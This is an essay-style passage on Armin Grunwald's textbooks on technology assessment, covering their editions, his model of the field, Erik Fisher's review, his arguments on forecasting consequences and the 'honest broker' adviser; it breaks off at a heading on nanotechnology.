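# Armin Grunwald's textbooks on technology assessment and their concepts of consequences, uncertainty and orientation

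## The books, their editions and the field they describe

Technology assessment (TA) is research and advice on the possible consequences of technology. Researchers do it for parliaments, for the public or with engineers. Its German name is *Technikfolgenabschätzung*, roughly "estimating what follows from technology". Armin Grunwald has written a German introduction to the field, published in four editions (2002, 2010, 2022 and 2025), and a more theoretical book in English, *Technology Assessment in Practice and Theory*.

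Grunwald trained as a physicist, then wrote luggage-handling software for an airport and studied philosophy to balance the job. In Grunwald and Frigo's *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology* (2026), a long written interview, he recalls first hearing of technology assessment at thirty, when his local newspaper reported that the German parliament was founding an office for it. He has headed the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe since 1999 and the parliamentary office, the TAB, since 2002.

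Demand for this kind of advice grew in the 1960s and 1970s. Until then, a belief in unlimited progress had prevailed, according to *Technology assessment*, an overview from DRZE, a German reference centre for bioethics. Environmental and social crises, some linked to technology, damaged that belief. Grunwald's examples in the interview include asbestos and the ozone hole, where the harm took decades to appear. He adds, drawing on the philosopher Hans Jonas, that the gravest problems tend to come from technology that works. Combustion engines and coal plants change the climate when they run as designed, so looking only for malfunctions would miss the effect.

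Technology also causes conflict, most sharply when one group benefits and another bears the damage. In *Demands for, and motivations of, technology assessment*, Decker and Grunwald (2024) write that people wanted consequences researched in advance partly because they hoped to avoid such conflicts. They stress that the wish for this research came from outside science.

Technology assessment began with politicians in the US Congress, whose concerns led to the creation of the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. Grunwald's encyclopedia chapter *Technology Assessment* dates the field from that event. *Technikfolgenabschätzung und Demokratie* (Grunwald, 2018) describes the office's main purpose as restoring the separation of powers, because a legislature that depends on the government's experts for its facts can hardly check the government. Several European parliaments then set up their own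 offices, including the German parliament in 1990.

### Four German editions and one English book

The Berlin publisher edition sigma published the first edition in 2002, the date given in Grunwald's own list, *Publications* (2024). *New textbook on technology assessment* (2022), an announcement by Grunwald's institute, ITAS, describes it as the first introduction to the subject in German. An undated contents list for Grunwald's *Technikfolgenabschätzung* from edition sigma is very likely from the 2002 book, since it has no edition number.

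That book has thirteen chapters in four parts. The first part covers the problems of modern technology. In the second, Grunwald discusses the field's vocabulary, its institutions and its rival concepts, from the "classical" one through citizen participation to the guideline of the German engineers' association. The third describes methods such as expert surveys, material-flow analysis, trend extrapolation and scenarios. The fourth addresses two opposing complaints, that technology assessment prevents technology and that it drums up acceptance for it. Another heading in that part, "Folgenlose Folgenforschung?", is a pun about research on consequences that has no consequences itself. The last chapter is about limits.

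This plan contains little theory. The section on defining the field, "Das Definitionsproblem", is three pages long, and philosophy of science gets four pages.

Grunwald largely restructured and reworded the text for the 2010 edition and added numerous sections, according to the publisher's description of Grunwald (2010), *Technikfolgenabschätzung*. The outline in that description still runs from social problems through institutions, concepts and methods to limits. It includes sample fields of practice but does not mention a theory. The publisher also cites a sociology journal that praised the first edition as carefully designed, comprehensive and highly balanced. A publisher's blurb is weak evidence of a book's quality, and other reviews of the German editions are hard to find.

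The theory appeared in English in *Technology Assessment in Practice and Theory* (Grunwald, 2018), which Routledge published in October 2018 with an official date of 2019. Grunwald planned seven chapters for the book. The first is a guide to the book, the second covers motivations, and the third covers technology assessment "in action". The fourth and fifth present the theory, first of the assessment process and then of technology assessment in society. The sixth returns to practice to draw lessons, and the seventh gives an outlook.

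Grunwald explains to Frigo why practice comes before theory in the title. The founders of technology assessment in Congress were responding to a political need. They probably had no explicit theory of what a parliament contributes to technology, although they must have assumed that it contributes something. Without such a practice, a theory of technology assessment would have no subject matter. Grunwald concludes that theoretical work has a duty to improve the practice, directly or indirectly, which explains the sixth chapter.

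The 2022 edition of the German introduction, now published by Nomos, has 283 pages, more than fifty of which form a theory chapter titled "Auf dem Weg zu einer Theorie" (on the way to a theory). The chapter covers the objects of technology assessment, the kinds of knowledge it needs and the norms behind it. Grunwald previously treated the definition of technology assessment as a "problem", but it is now one of the chapter's results. Like the theory in the English book, the chapter starts from the aim of technology assessment and its conceptual dimensions, so Grunwald seems to have taken the framework from there. Other additions respond to developments since the previous edition. ITAS lists debates over visionary technologies, stronger demands for participation, university teaching and the crisis of many democracies, and a further section covers lessons from the pandemic about vulnerability.

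The fourth edition of *Technikfolgenabschätzung* (Grunwald, 2025) appeared in May 2025. Its new sixth chapter, about thirty pages on the digital transformation, includes Grunwald's idea of "gradual disruption". The edition has 286 pages, only three more than the previous one, though the publisher calls it expanded. To make room, Grunwald shortened the theory, which now has the firmer title "outlines of a theory", and merged a retrospective chapter on fifty years of the field into the conclusion.

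A smaller change, in how Grunwald classifies methods, is better evidence of the theory's standing. In the early book he sorted them by task, such as stimulating creativity or consulting experts. In 2025 he sorts most of them by the three dimensions of his model, so students now learn the methods through the theory.

### The general model and the definition

A diagram on page 89 of the English book summarises the model. Its frame shows society's demand for advice and the field's response. The frame contains three fields of practice, three conceptual dimensions and one overriding aim, to enhance reflexivity. Erik Fisher, who works at Arizona State University on bringing social questions into laboratories, reviewed the book under its own title, *Technology assessment in practice and theory*. Fisher (2019) calls the model the heart of the book in several respects.

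Grunwald separates the fields by asking who has to form an opinion or take a decision:

- **Policy advice** is for parliaments and ministries. The assessors study the conditions that a state sets around technology, such as safety standards and research funding, and effects on jobs or competitiveness.
- **Public dialogue** is for citizens and interest groups, who deliberate themselves, for example in consensus conferences.
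- **The making of technology** is for engineers, with whom the assessors work on a particular product or system.

The last of these has no clear boundary. Grunwald thinks it would probably be the largest of the three if it included every engineering project that uses a life-cycle assessment (an inventory of a product's environmental burdens from production to disposal). He doesn't insist on the division, which is a practical aid for people who want to compare experiences. Methods such as scenario-building have a place in every field.

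The dimensions apply wherever technology is assessed. *Anticipation* means thinking ahead, which is unavoidable because nobody has data from the future. *Inclusion* means involving the people whom a technology affects. Grunwald takes this requirement from John Dewey and Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who feel the indirect effects of a decision should have a say in regulating those effects. He gives the example of a dictator who commissions a careful study of surveillance systems, compares their side effects and picks the one that opponents are least likely to hack. Even if the method were flawless, Grunwald would call it a deficient version of technology assessment, because the people under surveillance have no part in it.

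The third dimension, *complexity management*, means deciding what is relevant. A new kind of car affects roads, mines, jobs, cities and habits. No study could cover all of these effects, so somebody has to decide what to leave out and take responsibility for that choice. Grunwald has not quite settled on a name for this dimension and also uses "relevance" and "system thinking".

The last two dimensions conflict. Fisher admires Grunwald's frank admission, on page 98, that inclusion can increase complexity. Each additional group brings its own knowledge and values, which adds to the material to be sorted. Grunwald nevertheless holds that technology assessment needs all three dimensions. In the interview he also suggests that they would apply outside the West, but that people in other cultures should work out anything more specific.

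An earlier attempt by Grunwald at a theory also had three elements, including the assessment of impacts and compliance with scientific standards. *The hidden fourth dimension*, an article based on five sample projects, reports that practitioners interpreted those elements very differently and proposes reflection on norms as a fourth. Norms have a larger place in the newer framework. Inclusion is itself a democratic norm, and the theory chapters of 2022 and 2025 each have a section on normativity.

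Grunwald, restating the definition for Frigo, describes technology assessment as a set of "socio-epistemic practices serving the cognitive interest of enhancing reflexivity", intended to shape scientific and technological advance and the use of its results.

"Practices" is plural because the field consists of many different activities that existed before anyone theorised about them. They are "epistemic" because they produce knowledge, and "socio-" because they do so through a procedure among people who commission, contribute and object. A "cognitive interest" is the purpose for which someone wants the knowledge. Here the purpose is reflexivity, meaning that those who decide about technology should consider its consequences, the alternatives and their own assumptions more than they otherwise would. The closing words about use matter because Grunwald doubts that good design can determine what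 people later do with a device.

In *Technikfolgenabschätzung als „Assessment“ von Debatten*, Grunwald calls research on the consequences of technology for policy advice one of the classical descriptions of technology assessment. The new definition mentions neither consequences nor policy by name. This makes it wide enough to cover citizens' panels, engineering projects and studies of technologies whose consequences nobody can yet know, but it also makes the definition depend almost entirely on one word.

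### Fisher's objection

Fisher judges the book very favourably overall and calls the choice of reflexivity as the field's overarching aim a worthy conceptual innovation. But he writes that there is "no definition of the term" and little on how reflexivity differs between a parliament, a public forum and an engineering team. He also says the book lacks a distinction that other scholars draw between reflection, roughly thinking hard about an object, and reflexivity, which includes thinking about how one's own standpoint shapes what one sees.

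This seems right, and more damaging than Fisher's friendly tone suggests. If reflexivity is the aim, an assessor needs some way to tell whether a study has increased it. The interview provides a partial answer. In it, Grunwald compares the assessor to a mapmaker who draws alternative routes into the future and notes the costs, benefits and conflicts along each, and he says that decisions made with such a map are more reflexive. So one can at least ask whether decision-makers had more than one option in front of them and knew the arguments for and against each. It is much harder to check whether they also examined their own assumptions, and the map metaphor doesn't help with that.

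Fisher's other complaint about reflexivity is that the book does not credit earlier work. He doubts that Grunwald would have arrived at this aim, at this point in the field's history, without the forerunners of responsible research and innovation (RRI), an approach from American and European research policy that brings ethical and social questions into research. Fisher has a stake in this, because one of the forerunners he names is Socio-Technical Integration Research, a programme he developed in which social scientists and humanities scholars work alongside researchers in the laboratory.

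The record is mixed. Grunwald certainly knew the work, since his publication list includes a 2014 editorial, written with Fisher and two others, on the reasons for founding a journal of responsible innovation, and a 2016 book on the subject. But the list also includes a 2004 article whose subtitle begins "the need for reflexivity and learning", published two years before the earliest of the laboratory studies that Fisher cites. A title proves little about content, but this one suggests that Grunwald used the word "reflexivity" early. He also has another source for it, the sociology of "reflexive modernization", to which he relates technology assessment in the interview.

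The interview is also the nearest thing to a reply to the review, although Grunwald doesn't mention the review in his answer on responsible innovation. There he traces the descent in the opposite direction, calling technology assessment "one of the main roots of RRI" and describing RRI as a younger, related field that made an old concern with responsibility explicit. Frigo remarks that the book left the relationship undeveloped for lack of space. The two claims of descent are compatible, since a younger field can borrow from an older one and later influence it, but Grunwald's answer doesn't settle the specific question about reflexivity.

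Smolka and Fisher wrote the chapter on this kind of laboratory work, *Technology assessment in science and engineering*, for the *Handbook of Technology Assessment*, which Grunwald edited in 2024. They present Fisher's programme as a practical approach to technology assessment. They also cite Grunwald's general model, in which integration is a key element of the assessment process, as one example of the renewed interest in integration in 2019.

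## What counts as a consequence, and what can be known about it in advance

The English name of the field, technology assessment (TA), is slightly misleading. In a passage that Fisher singles out, Grunwald writes that "TA cannot be an assessment of technology" (page 102 of the English book). On the next page, he names consequences as the objects of assessment. The German name is more exact because it includes the word for consequences.

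When a parliament commissions a technology assessment, the consequences to be studied have not happened yet, so nobody can inspect them. Grunwald calls them "absent" in his interview with Frigo. Engineers can examine a new battery, for example, but not how it will be scrapped in 2050. Grunwald contrasts his field with environmental impact assessment, which authorities require before they permit a dam or a factory. Those assessors follow standard steps and need sound data, because opponents may challenge the result in court. For a technology that is still in development, such data often don't exist.

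Assessors care especially about side effects. *Traditional and modern Technology Assessment*, a teaching text from Delft, quotes a definition by Joseph Coates that emphasises effects that are "unintended, indirect or delayed". Gotthard Bechmann, a sociologist at ITAS, argued in a 1994 paper that side effects are the real problem because inventors and promoters describe the intended benefits of their own accord. The paper is now available in English in *Back to the Roots* by Grunwald, Krings and colleagues (2025), a collection of early German work.

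Jonas's point about technology that works helps to explain why people overlook side effects. Asbestos insulated buildings and CFCs cooled refrigerators as intended, but CFCs also damaged the ozone layer. Grunwald adds social media, where hate speech and manipulation spread because the platforms function well. Slow effects such as biodiversity loss are also hard to recognise while they are happening, and people then argue about whether others are exaggerating them or playing them down. Bechmann thought that better planning could not remove side effects altogether, because they are part of purposeful action. Anyone who pursues a goal efficiently has to ignore much else.

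### Why good design does not settle the matter

Engineers could try to build the right values into a technology from the start. The Association of German Engineers listed such values in a 1991 guideline, among them environmental compatibility and the common good, and later approaches such as value-sensitive design and privacy by design have the same aim. Grunwald thinks this is much better than designing for the market alone. He objects only to the assumption that good values in the design will largely prevent unintended effects, in which he finds "some relicts of determinism". People use devices in ways that no designer had in mind, so someone has to keep watching for unintended effects after a product goes on sale.

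Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt. People who hold it usually also believe that a finished technology determines its own effects. Early technology assessment was itself open to the charge of determinism. In a 1992 paper that Grunwald and colleagues summarise, Thomas Petermann discussed critics who accused the field of treating technology as an outside force and its consequences as fixed.

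Grunwald rejects the idea that a technology dictates its effects, because users are inventive. He also rejects the idea that technology develops by an inner logic. Here he draws on the social constructivists, sociologists who explain technologies as the result of choices by people and groups. Their work, which he discovered in the 1990s, persuaded him that assessors could help to shape technology as well as study its effects. He also calls determinism "the ideology of the powerful", because it allows the companies that steer a technology to hide their responsibility.

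Determinism may be convenient for the powerful, which is a reason to be suspicious of people who profess it, but it could still be true. The case against it has to rest on the evidence about users and choices, which supports only a moderate conclusion. Petermann had already warned against the opposite error, the belief that people can design technology however they like.

### The argument of 1996

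If users keep the future open, it is unclear what an assessor can know about it. Grunwald answers this question in an early paper, *The epistemological status and cognitive limits of technology assessment* (Grunwald 2025). It was published in German in 1996, in a volume on sustainability as a guiding idea for technology design, and 2025 is the year of the English translation. Many colleagues at the time were more interested in how to communicate results and get politicians to act on them. Grunwald thought they should first ask what assessors can know, because advice that reaches its audience and then turns out to be nonsense will discredit the advisers.

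Grunwald starts with a definition of truth from the school of philosophy he draws on, in which a statement is true if its justification holds in every situation. Statements about analytic consequences can meet this standard. These consequences follow from a machine's design plan and occur whenever anyone uses the machine, so laboratory tests can settle whether a statement about them is correct. Contingent consequences depend on the circumstances in which people use the machine. Statements about them rest on forecasts of future situations, so nobody can establish in advance whether they are true.

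An electric bicycle (not Grunwald's example) illustrates the difference between analytic and contingent consequences. The motor uses a certain amount of electricity per kilometre at a given speed and load, and the battery loses capacity with recharging. These effects are analytic because anyone with the design plan can work them out and check them on a test bench. Whether electric bicycles reduce a city's emissions is contingent. Emissions fall if riders leave a car at home, but rise slightly if they used to walk or pedal. The result depends on petrol prices, cycle lanes and how far people live from work, so it could differ between two cities with identical bicycles.

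The assessor still needs the analytic figure first, because any estimate for the whole city depends on the electricity used per kilometre. Grunwald makes the same point in general terms, but adds that contingent consequences usually matter more in practice.

The distinction is less clear for the field's own classic cases, where a consequence that a laboratory could test in principle may still come as a surprise. The reaction by which chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone does not depend on people's habits, so it looks analytic. Yet for decades nobody derived it from the design of a refrigerator, because nobody thought to look at the upper atmosphere. The extent of the damage also depended on how many refrigerators and spray cans people bought.

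Assessors cannot know whether a contingent statement is true. Grunwald concludes that they can neither guarantee the reliability of such statements nor reliably determine its degree, because a reliability rating is itself a forecast. Suppose an assessor predicts that a third of trips by electric bicycle will replace car trips, and rates this forecast as 80 per cent reliable. The rating concerns how the forecast will fare in the future, so one can ask how reliable the rating is, and the answer would be another forecast. Grunwald sees this as an infinite regress.

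Grunwald then considers falsifiability, the requirement that a scientific claim be open to refutation. It works for claims that a technology will achieve its purpose, because the technology may visibly fail. It works less well for forecasts of demand or acceptance, because people may act on a forecast and so make it come true or fail. And when a government chooses one of several options, nobody will learn what the others would have led to. Bechmann found a similar problem in early warning. If people heed a warning, nobody can check afterwards whether the damage would have occurred, and if they ignore it, the warning was useless. Grunwald also objects on practical grounds that scientists repeat an experiment under varied conditions to refute a hypothesis, whereas a society usually introduces a technology once and wants it to succeed.

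Forecasts would be more reliable if there were laws of social development comparable to the laws of physics. Grunwald denies that anyone could prove such a law. Researchers would have to produce the same starting situation repeatedly and observe the same effect each time. They can do this with a motor but not with people, because people learn. A city that has lived with electric bicycles for five years has new habits and opinions, and no set of instructions would restore it to its earlier state. Grunwald therefore holds that one should not speak of laws of social development at all, or make predictions from them.

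Quantifying social effects has a related limit. Physicists have measurement rules that give the same result regardless of who applies them or where, but there is no such universal procedure for determining the monetary value of a good, which depends partly on political and ethical questions. Grunwald holds that assessors can still be objective, because they can argue objectively about qualities as well as quantities.

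Before a decision is made, a forecast can be judged only by its justification. An assessor should give reasons for it that anyone can follow and criticise, whatever their own interests. Grunwald contrasts this with fortune-telling, where the prediction may be astonishingly right in a particular case but the listener can only believe or disbelieve it. When a forecast is justified, people who disagree about a technology can examine the same premises and argue about them. If reliability were the decisive standard, they would have to wait to see what happened, and by then the decision would already have been made.

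This standard relies heavily on the audience's willingness to be persuaded by arguments. In the English book, Grunwald suggests that "really good arguments" may be stronger than social perceptions and acceptance. Fisher doubts this in a post-truth era. In the interview, Grunwald concedes that some will think him too idealistic, but he replies that arguments repeatedly influence politics despite strong interests and lobbying.

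### Advisers who predict anyway

The sociologist Johannes Weyer raised a more basic objection in 1994. As Grunwald quotes him, Weyer observed that experts keep delivering reports in which they anticipate the future and take part in planning it, although the theorists call this impossible. He also asked what technology assessment could be useful for, if not for reasonably reliable predictions of how technology will develop.

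Grunwald answers that Weyer has misunderstood the task. Assessors give reasons for thinking that a particular decision would have particular consequences, rather than forecasting the course of "the" technology. Planning does not require foreseeing the future either, because people can plan with shared purposes and the knowledge they have. Grunwald puts this more strongly in *Shaping the present by futures*, where he argues that, strictly speaking, nobody can shape the future, and people can only intervene in the present and hope that developments will go the way they intended.

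This answers Weyer only in part. The statement "If the city builds cycle lanes, car traffic will fall" is about one decision and can still be wrong. A mayor about to spend money on the lanes will want to understand the reasons, but also to know how often such reasoning has been right.

Grunwald does not discuss track records in the paper, though they seem the obvious way out of the regress. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events they gave a 70 per cent chance happened about 70 per cent of the time. This can be checked against past events without another forecast. Relying on the forecaster again does assume that their skill will last, so in strict logic the regress remains. But an engineer who relies on yesterday's bench test makes the same kind of assumption about how the motor will run tomorrow. If the regress ruled out reliability ratings for forecasts, it would also rule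 them out for machines.

Grunwald could reply that a society, unlike the engineer's test bench, cannot be set up again. That would be fair, but his case would then rest on the argument about reproducibility, and the regress would add little. Exact reproduction isn't always necessary either. Meteorologists cannot recreate a past day's atmosphere, but they still know how often it rains when they forecast a 70 per cent chance of rain. However, they make thousands of forecasts and learn the results within days, and their forecasts do not affect the weather.

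Technology assessors rarely work under such conditions. Grunwald and colleagues, summarising a 1981 paper on risk by Erwin Münch and Ortwin Renn, note that probability estimates depend on large numbers of events. But a parliament may decide only once whether to permit a technology, the results may take thirty years to appear, and the public may change its behaviour because of the forecast. Track records can therefore help with smaller questions inside a study, such as how many electric bicycles shops will sell next year, but they help much less with how those bicycles will have changed the suburbs by 2050.

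Grunwald weakens his stronger claim by presuming that an empirical study would find well-founded predictions to be more accurate, in most cases, than unfounded ones. Such a study would measure the reliability of a whole class of forecasts, which the regress was supposed to prevent. He can still claim that nobody can measure the reliability of a one-off, long-range forecast about people who will react to it. Reliability can also be part of a forecast's justification, since an assessor can publish a track record for everyone to examine as one reason to believe the forecast.

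### Too early or too late

While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know its effects. Once they know the effects, they have put in so much money and effort that change is hardly feasible. David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980 and proposed keeping technologies flexible so that people could correct them later. De Jong (2025) objects in *Ethics Readiness of Technology* that designers need foresight to know where flexibility will matter, and that in practice keeping a technology flexible often means only reviewing it periodically.

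Grunwald considers the dilemma exaggerated. In Grunwald and Frigo's interview, he attributes the exaggeration to a strict division between early and late, which he thinks theorists have invented. He says that assessment is "always in between", never simply too early or too late, and that the assessor's task should change with the knowledge available.

Early in a technology's development, assessors lack reliable knowledge of its consequences, so they clarify terms, work out what is really new and identify what is at stake. For human enhancement, for example, they would ask what "enhancement" means and how it relates to ideas of human nature. They can also study the visions that people attach to the technology, as hermeneutic assessment does. Grunwald states explicitly that this work only prepares for an assessment of the technology.

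In the middle stage, possible products and fields of application become visible. Assessors can then make their first statements about consequences, write scenarios for introducing the technology and advise politicians on suitable conditions for it. Later, when specific designs are under discussion, they can work with engineers and use methods such as systems analysis. Grunwald gives the example of whether it is responsible to use nanoparticles to make food last longer. On a question this concrete, decision-makers can expect specific alternatives, for instance on labelling or consumer protection. He adds that, as a general rule, the more speculative statements about consequences are, the less they can guide concrete political decisions.

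The division of tasks is sensible, but Grunwald's argument against Collingridge's dilemma is weak. He says that the dilemma would make technology assessment impossible, that technology assessment nevertheless works in practice, and that the dilemma must therefore rest on a false premise. Weyer once argued against Grunwald in much the same way, inferring what the theory must allow from what advisers do. Collingridge was also concerned with control, and assessors can be busy at every stage without anyone controlling the technology.

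Grunwald concedes that in the early stage the lack of knowledge "fully applies". The different job he gives the assessor there does not supply the missing knowledge. His answer therefore depends on the middle stage, when people know enough to choose and can still change course. Some technologies may hardly have such a period. Grunwald worries that faster innovation could eliminate this period, because careful deliberation takes time. Assessment would then always come too late, which he calls "the ultimate victory of technology determinism", though he doesn't predict it.

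De Jong's proposal is close to Grunwald's and draws on his work, so their agreement is not independent support. De Jong ties the choice of method to a technology's "ethics readiness", the extent to which it is ready for detailed ethical scrutiny. He links this to the nine technology readiness levels, which NASA originally developed and which now run from basic research to market launch. At levels 1 to 3, ethicists should study the meanings people give to a technology, including their visions and concepts. At levels 4 to 6, they should begin to examine the consequences of particular devices and uses, and from level 7 consequences should be their main concern.

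A scale can be used to check whether a debate suits the technology's stage of development. De Jong does this for quantum technologies, placing quantum computing and communication at the lowest levels and quantum sensing much nearer to use. De Jong finds that ethicists write mostly about the possible impacts of computing and communication and rather neglect sensing, where questions about impact would be more appropriate. Grunwald's looser stages could support the same criticism, but they would leave more room for dispute about which stage a technology has reached.

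However, a technology's maturity and knowledge of its consequences do not always increase together. De Jong puts large quantum computers at the bottom of the scale, but they could break widely used encryption, and people are already preparing replacements. De Jong suggests that the possible damage may be severe enough to justify an exception if expectations about the technology are realistic, and leaves the exact conditions to further research.

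Grunwald's distinction from 1996 suggests another reason. The machine's ability to solve the mathematical problems behind the encryption follows from how it would compute, so it is close to an analytic consequence, which people could work out before anyone had built the machine. Who would use it, against whom and when are contingent. An assessor who considered the kind of consequence as well as the maturity of the technology would not have to treat the case as an exception.

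## How uncertain knowledge can still guide decisions

A city council voting on cycle lanes this year must decide before it can know how they will affect the suburbs by 2050. Grunwald uses the term *orientation* for knowledge and reasons that help people make such decisions without making the decisions for them. In Grunwald and Frigo's interview, he says that a map of alternative options "will orientate but not determine" what decision-makers do.

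The term "orientation" has a history in German philosophy. The philosopher Jürgen Mittelstraß distinguishes *Verfügungswissen*, knowledge of causes, effects and means, from *Orientierungswissen*, knowledge of which ends are justified. An engineer may know how to build a reactor without knowing whether anyone should build one. Grunwald makes a similar distinction in an older essay on ethics and sociology, available in English in *Back to the Roots*. He writes that anyone who wants to steer technology must know the situation, the means and the direction, and he calls only knowledge of the direction "orientation knowledge". Surveys cannot supply this knowledge because they measure only whether people accept a technology, not whether it deserves acceptance.

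It is hard to tell whether Grunwald took the idea from Mittelstraß. In the interview he traces his view of rationality to American pragmatism, discourse theory and "methodical constructivism". Mittelstraß belongs to that constructivist school, so a shared background is likely. But Grunwald later uses "orientation" more broadly, to mean everything technology assessment offers a decision-maker, including forecasts and options as well as arguments about ends.

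### Five types of knowledge and three tests

Grunwald lists five types of knowledge that an assessment may need and relates them to three kinds of rationality described by the American philosopher Nicholas Rescher. Cognitive rationality concerns whether a statement is well founded, practical rationality concerns whether an action suits its purpose, and evaluative rationality concerns whether the purpose is justifiable. The questions in this table are examples for a city considering subsidies for electric bicycles.

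| Type of knowledge | Question for the city | Rationality |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | How do people travel now, and why? | Cognitive |
| Prospective | How might they travel in ten years? | Cognitive |
| Hermeneutic | What do people mean by a "city of the future"? | Cognitive |
| Instrumental | Would a subsidy or new lanes replace more car trips? | Practical |
| Normative | Is it right to aim for fewer cars? | Evaluative |

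The last row is complicated because, as Grunwald points out, a justified purpose does not make every consequence of pursuing it acceptable. The city may have good reasons to want more bicycles, but it still has to judge whether the accidents they cause are acceptable. The dictator's study of surveillance systems could be cognitively and practically sound, but it would fail the evaluative test.

In the late 1990s Grunwald worked on an approach called "rational technology assessment" under the philosopher Carl Friedrich Gethmann. Its supporters held that people can settle disputes about norms by giving reasons, while many social scientists regarded value judgements as merely subjective. Grunwald has not used the label for over ten years, partly because it made other approaches sound irrational. He still holds the basic view but does not claim that such reasoning yields universally valid results.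 People can argue productively only if they already agree on something, such as a common goal, and what they agree on varies from case to case.

### If/then chains

Grunwald describes the results of an assessment as complex sets of if/then chains. The "if" part states the premises, which may include values as well as facts, and the "then" part states what follows from them. Assessors are responsible for whether the conclusions follow from the premises. They have no mandate to make the premises binding, because that is a matter for public deliberation and elected bodies.

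In an example with invented numbers, a city could spend €5 million on subsidies of €500 each for 10,000 electric bicycles. Each bicycle travels 2,000 kilometres a year for ten years, and the electricity it uses causes 5 grams of CO₂ per kilometre. A car emits 150 grams per kilometre. The simplifying assumptions are that nobody would have bought an electric bicycle without the subsidy, that trips that don't replace car journeys replace walking or riding ordinary bicycles, and that emissions from manufacturing don't count.

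If half the kilometres replace car journeys, each bicycle saves 140 kilograms of CO₂ a year, and the city pays about €360 per tonne avoided. If only a tenth do, the saving is 20 kilograms and the price is €2,500 per tonne. The assessor can also work backwards from the most the council is willing to pay. If that is €500 per tonne, the subsidy is worthwhile only if at least 37 per cent of the kilometres replace car journeys.

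The assessor is responsible for the 37 per cent figure, and the council for the €500 figure. The council may also have a different aim, such as helping people without cars reach their jobs. In that case, a low share of replaced car journeys hardly counts against the subsidy, because these people had no car journeys to replace.

The example also shows a gap in Grunwald's division of labour. A council can set a price limit or an aim by voting, but the "if", that riders will leave their cars at home, is a factual assumption, and someone has to judge how plausible it is. Assessors therefore have to justify more than the link between the "if" and the "then". They also have to explain to the council why they expect the real share to be above or below 37 per cent, which brings back the problems of forecasting. The chain still helps, because the council can see which assumption its decision depends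 on.

Grunwald wants assessors to disclose every premise their conclusions depend on, because hidden premises lead to misunderstanding and ideology. He follows the philosopher Helen Longino, who holds that the quality of knowledge depends on the possibility of criticism. He wants criticism from three groups. Scientists can notice where a study contradicts established findings. Organised stakeholders, such as a motorists' association or bicycle dealers, bring their own knowledge, values and interests. Citizens who take an interest but have no direct stake may question what the other two groups take for granted.

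Criticism from outside science may correct a study and may also make its result more acceptable to the people who took part, but these two purposes do not always agree. Fisher notes that Grunwald acknowledges a possible conflict between social legitimation and the quality of knowledge on page 125 of the English book. If every group in the city agreed on a replacement share of 60 per cent, the figure could still be wrong.

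### The honest broker

An adviser who leaves the "if" to others must offer more than one option. Grunwald adopts the role that the American political scientist Roger Pielke calls the "honest broker", who sets out alternatives instead of campaigning for one. The TAB, the German parliament's technology assessment office, likewise gives members options, whereas academies of science often make categorical recommendations. Parliament chooses the topics, and a contract guarantees the researchers' scientific autonomy in carrying out the studies.

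Grunwald thinks such a restrained adviser can still be influential. He gives the example of the TAB's study of a long, widespread power cut, which had an impact before its results came out because raising the question was enough. A new option can also change how people see the old ones, and it undermines politicians who claim that there is no alternative.

This is also Grunwald's answer to the charge of technocracy, or rule by experts. In 1975 the sociologist Brian Wynne published an early critique of technology assessment, which Grunwald remembers as an accusation of technocratic bias. Grunwald explains such criticism partly by the fact that technology assessment grew up inside political institutions, while its critics in the sociology of science worked at universities and could attack the system from outside. He replies that advisers who open up alternatives do the opposite of technocrats,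 who narrow them to one best solution.

Presenting several options works against an adviser who dictates the answer, but less well against one who chooses which options to list. A list of four options can be as restrictive as a single recommendation if it leaves out an important fifth. Grunwald openly describes how such omissions could happen. Assessors who depend on public money may hesitate to question economic growth, for example, for fear of losing their funding, and he calls the result self-censorship. The parliamentary groups on the TAB's supervising committee must agree on the topics and approve the results, which helps protect it from party bias but not from assumptions that all the parties share. Outside criticism is probably the better remedy, provided the critics can add options as well as comment on them.

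There is also a dispute about whether technology assessment can be neutral at all. In the 1970s some assessors tried to stay out of value conflicts and only report them. Grunwald says that this approach has disappeared. In 1999 he argued that the TAB could not strictly separate description from prescription, although its statutes barred it from making recommendations, because the choice of terms already carries values. For example, calling crops "improved" implies a different judgment from calling them "manipulated".

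Grunwald now holds that assessors should be neutral between parties and leave the decision to others, but be open about the values they use. He counts democracy, human rights and sustainable development among the foundations of the field. He says technology assessment "cannot remain neutral" if a movement wants to deprive minorities of civil rights or abolish inclusive democracy.

Treating democracy as a fixed foundation seems consistent, because without it no legitimate body could decide which premises to adopt. Sustainable development is harder to justify as a fixed foundation, because many voters rank it below economic growth and are entitled to do so. An honest broker could treat it as one more premise and write, "If sustainability is the aim, option B is better." Grunwald's own theory seems to favour this conditional form.

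All of this presupposes that arguments matter. Fisher doubts that good arguments are stronger than social perceptions, but whether this is right depends on what "stronger" means. A good argument may justify a decision better than a favourable opinion poll does, even if the poll has more influence on the vote. Fisher's remark challenges only the claim that good arguments have more influence, which Grunwald maintains in the interview with little evidence. He calls his view a "normative conviction".

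Grunwald had already acknowledged a limit to this conviction in the older essay. He wrote that no argument can counter the people who shape technology if they do not want to reflect on ethics at all, though he added that the willingness to do so is deeply rooted in how modern society sees itself. Fisher in effect worries that this willingness has weakened since then, and Grunwald's theory offers no remedy for that.

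### Forecasts, scenarios and interpretation

How much an adviser can offer also depends on how far the available pictures of the future agree. In *Die hermeneutische Erweiterung der Technikfolgenabschätzung* (the hermeneutic extension of technology assessment), Grunwald (2015) distinguishes three modes of orientation. He illustrates them with a cone that widens from the present towards the future, but warns that the image wrongly suggests a fixed edge.

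In the *prognostic* mode the cone has an angle of zero, so there is only one future. Decision-makers take the forecast as given and look for the best response to it. Early technology assessment took this approach, modelled on astronomy. But societies, unlike the systems astronomers study, are not closed. Grunwald sees a benefit in this, because a fully predictable future would leave nothing to shape.

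The *scenario* mode replaces the forecast with several possible futures, often a best case, a worst case and business as usual. Decision-makers then look for a robust strategy, one that does reasonably well in all of them. A city unsure about future petrol prices might build lanes that it could later open to buses. Grunwald thinks this mode matters most because it covers by far the largest range of cases. It fails when nobody can give good reasons for treating some futures as possible and ruling out others.

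When that happens, the cone opens to 180 degrees and no longer guides anyone. In the *hermeneutic* mode, assessors interpret the pictures of the future that people hold today instead of asking what will happen. Mehnert and Grunwald (2024), in *Hermeneutic technology assessment*, call these pictures "present futures", as opposed to the "future present", the moment that will in fact arrive. Assessors can study present futures because people make them now, out of current knowledge, values, hopes and fears.

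### Nanotechnology between paradise and apocalypse

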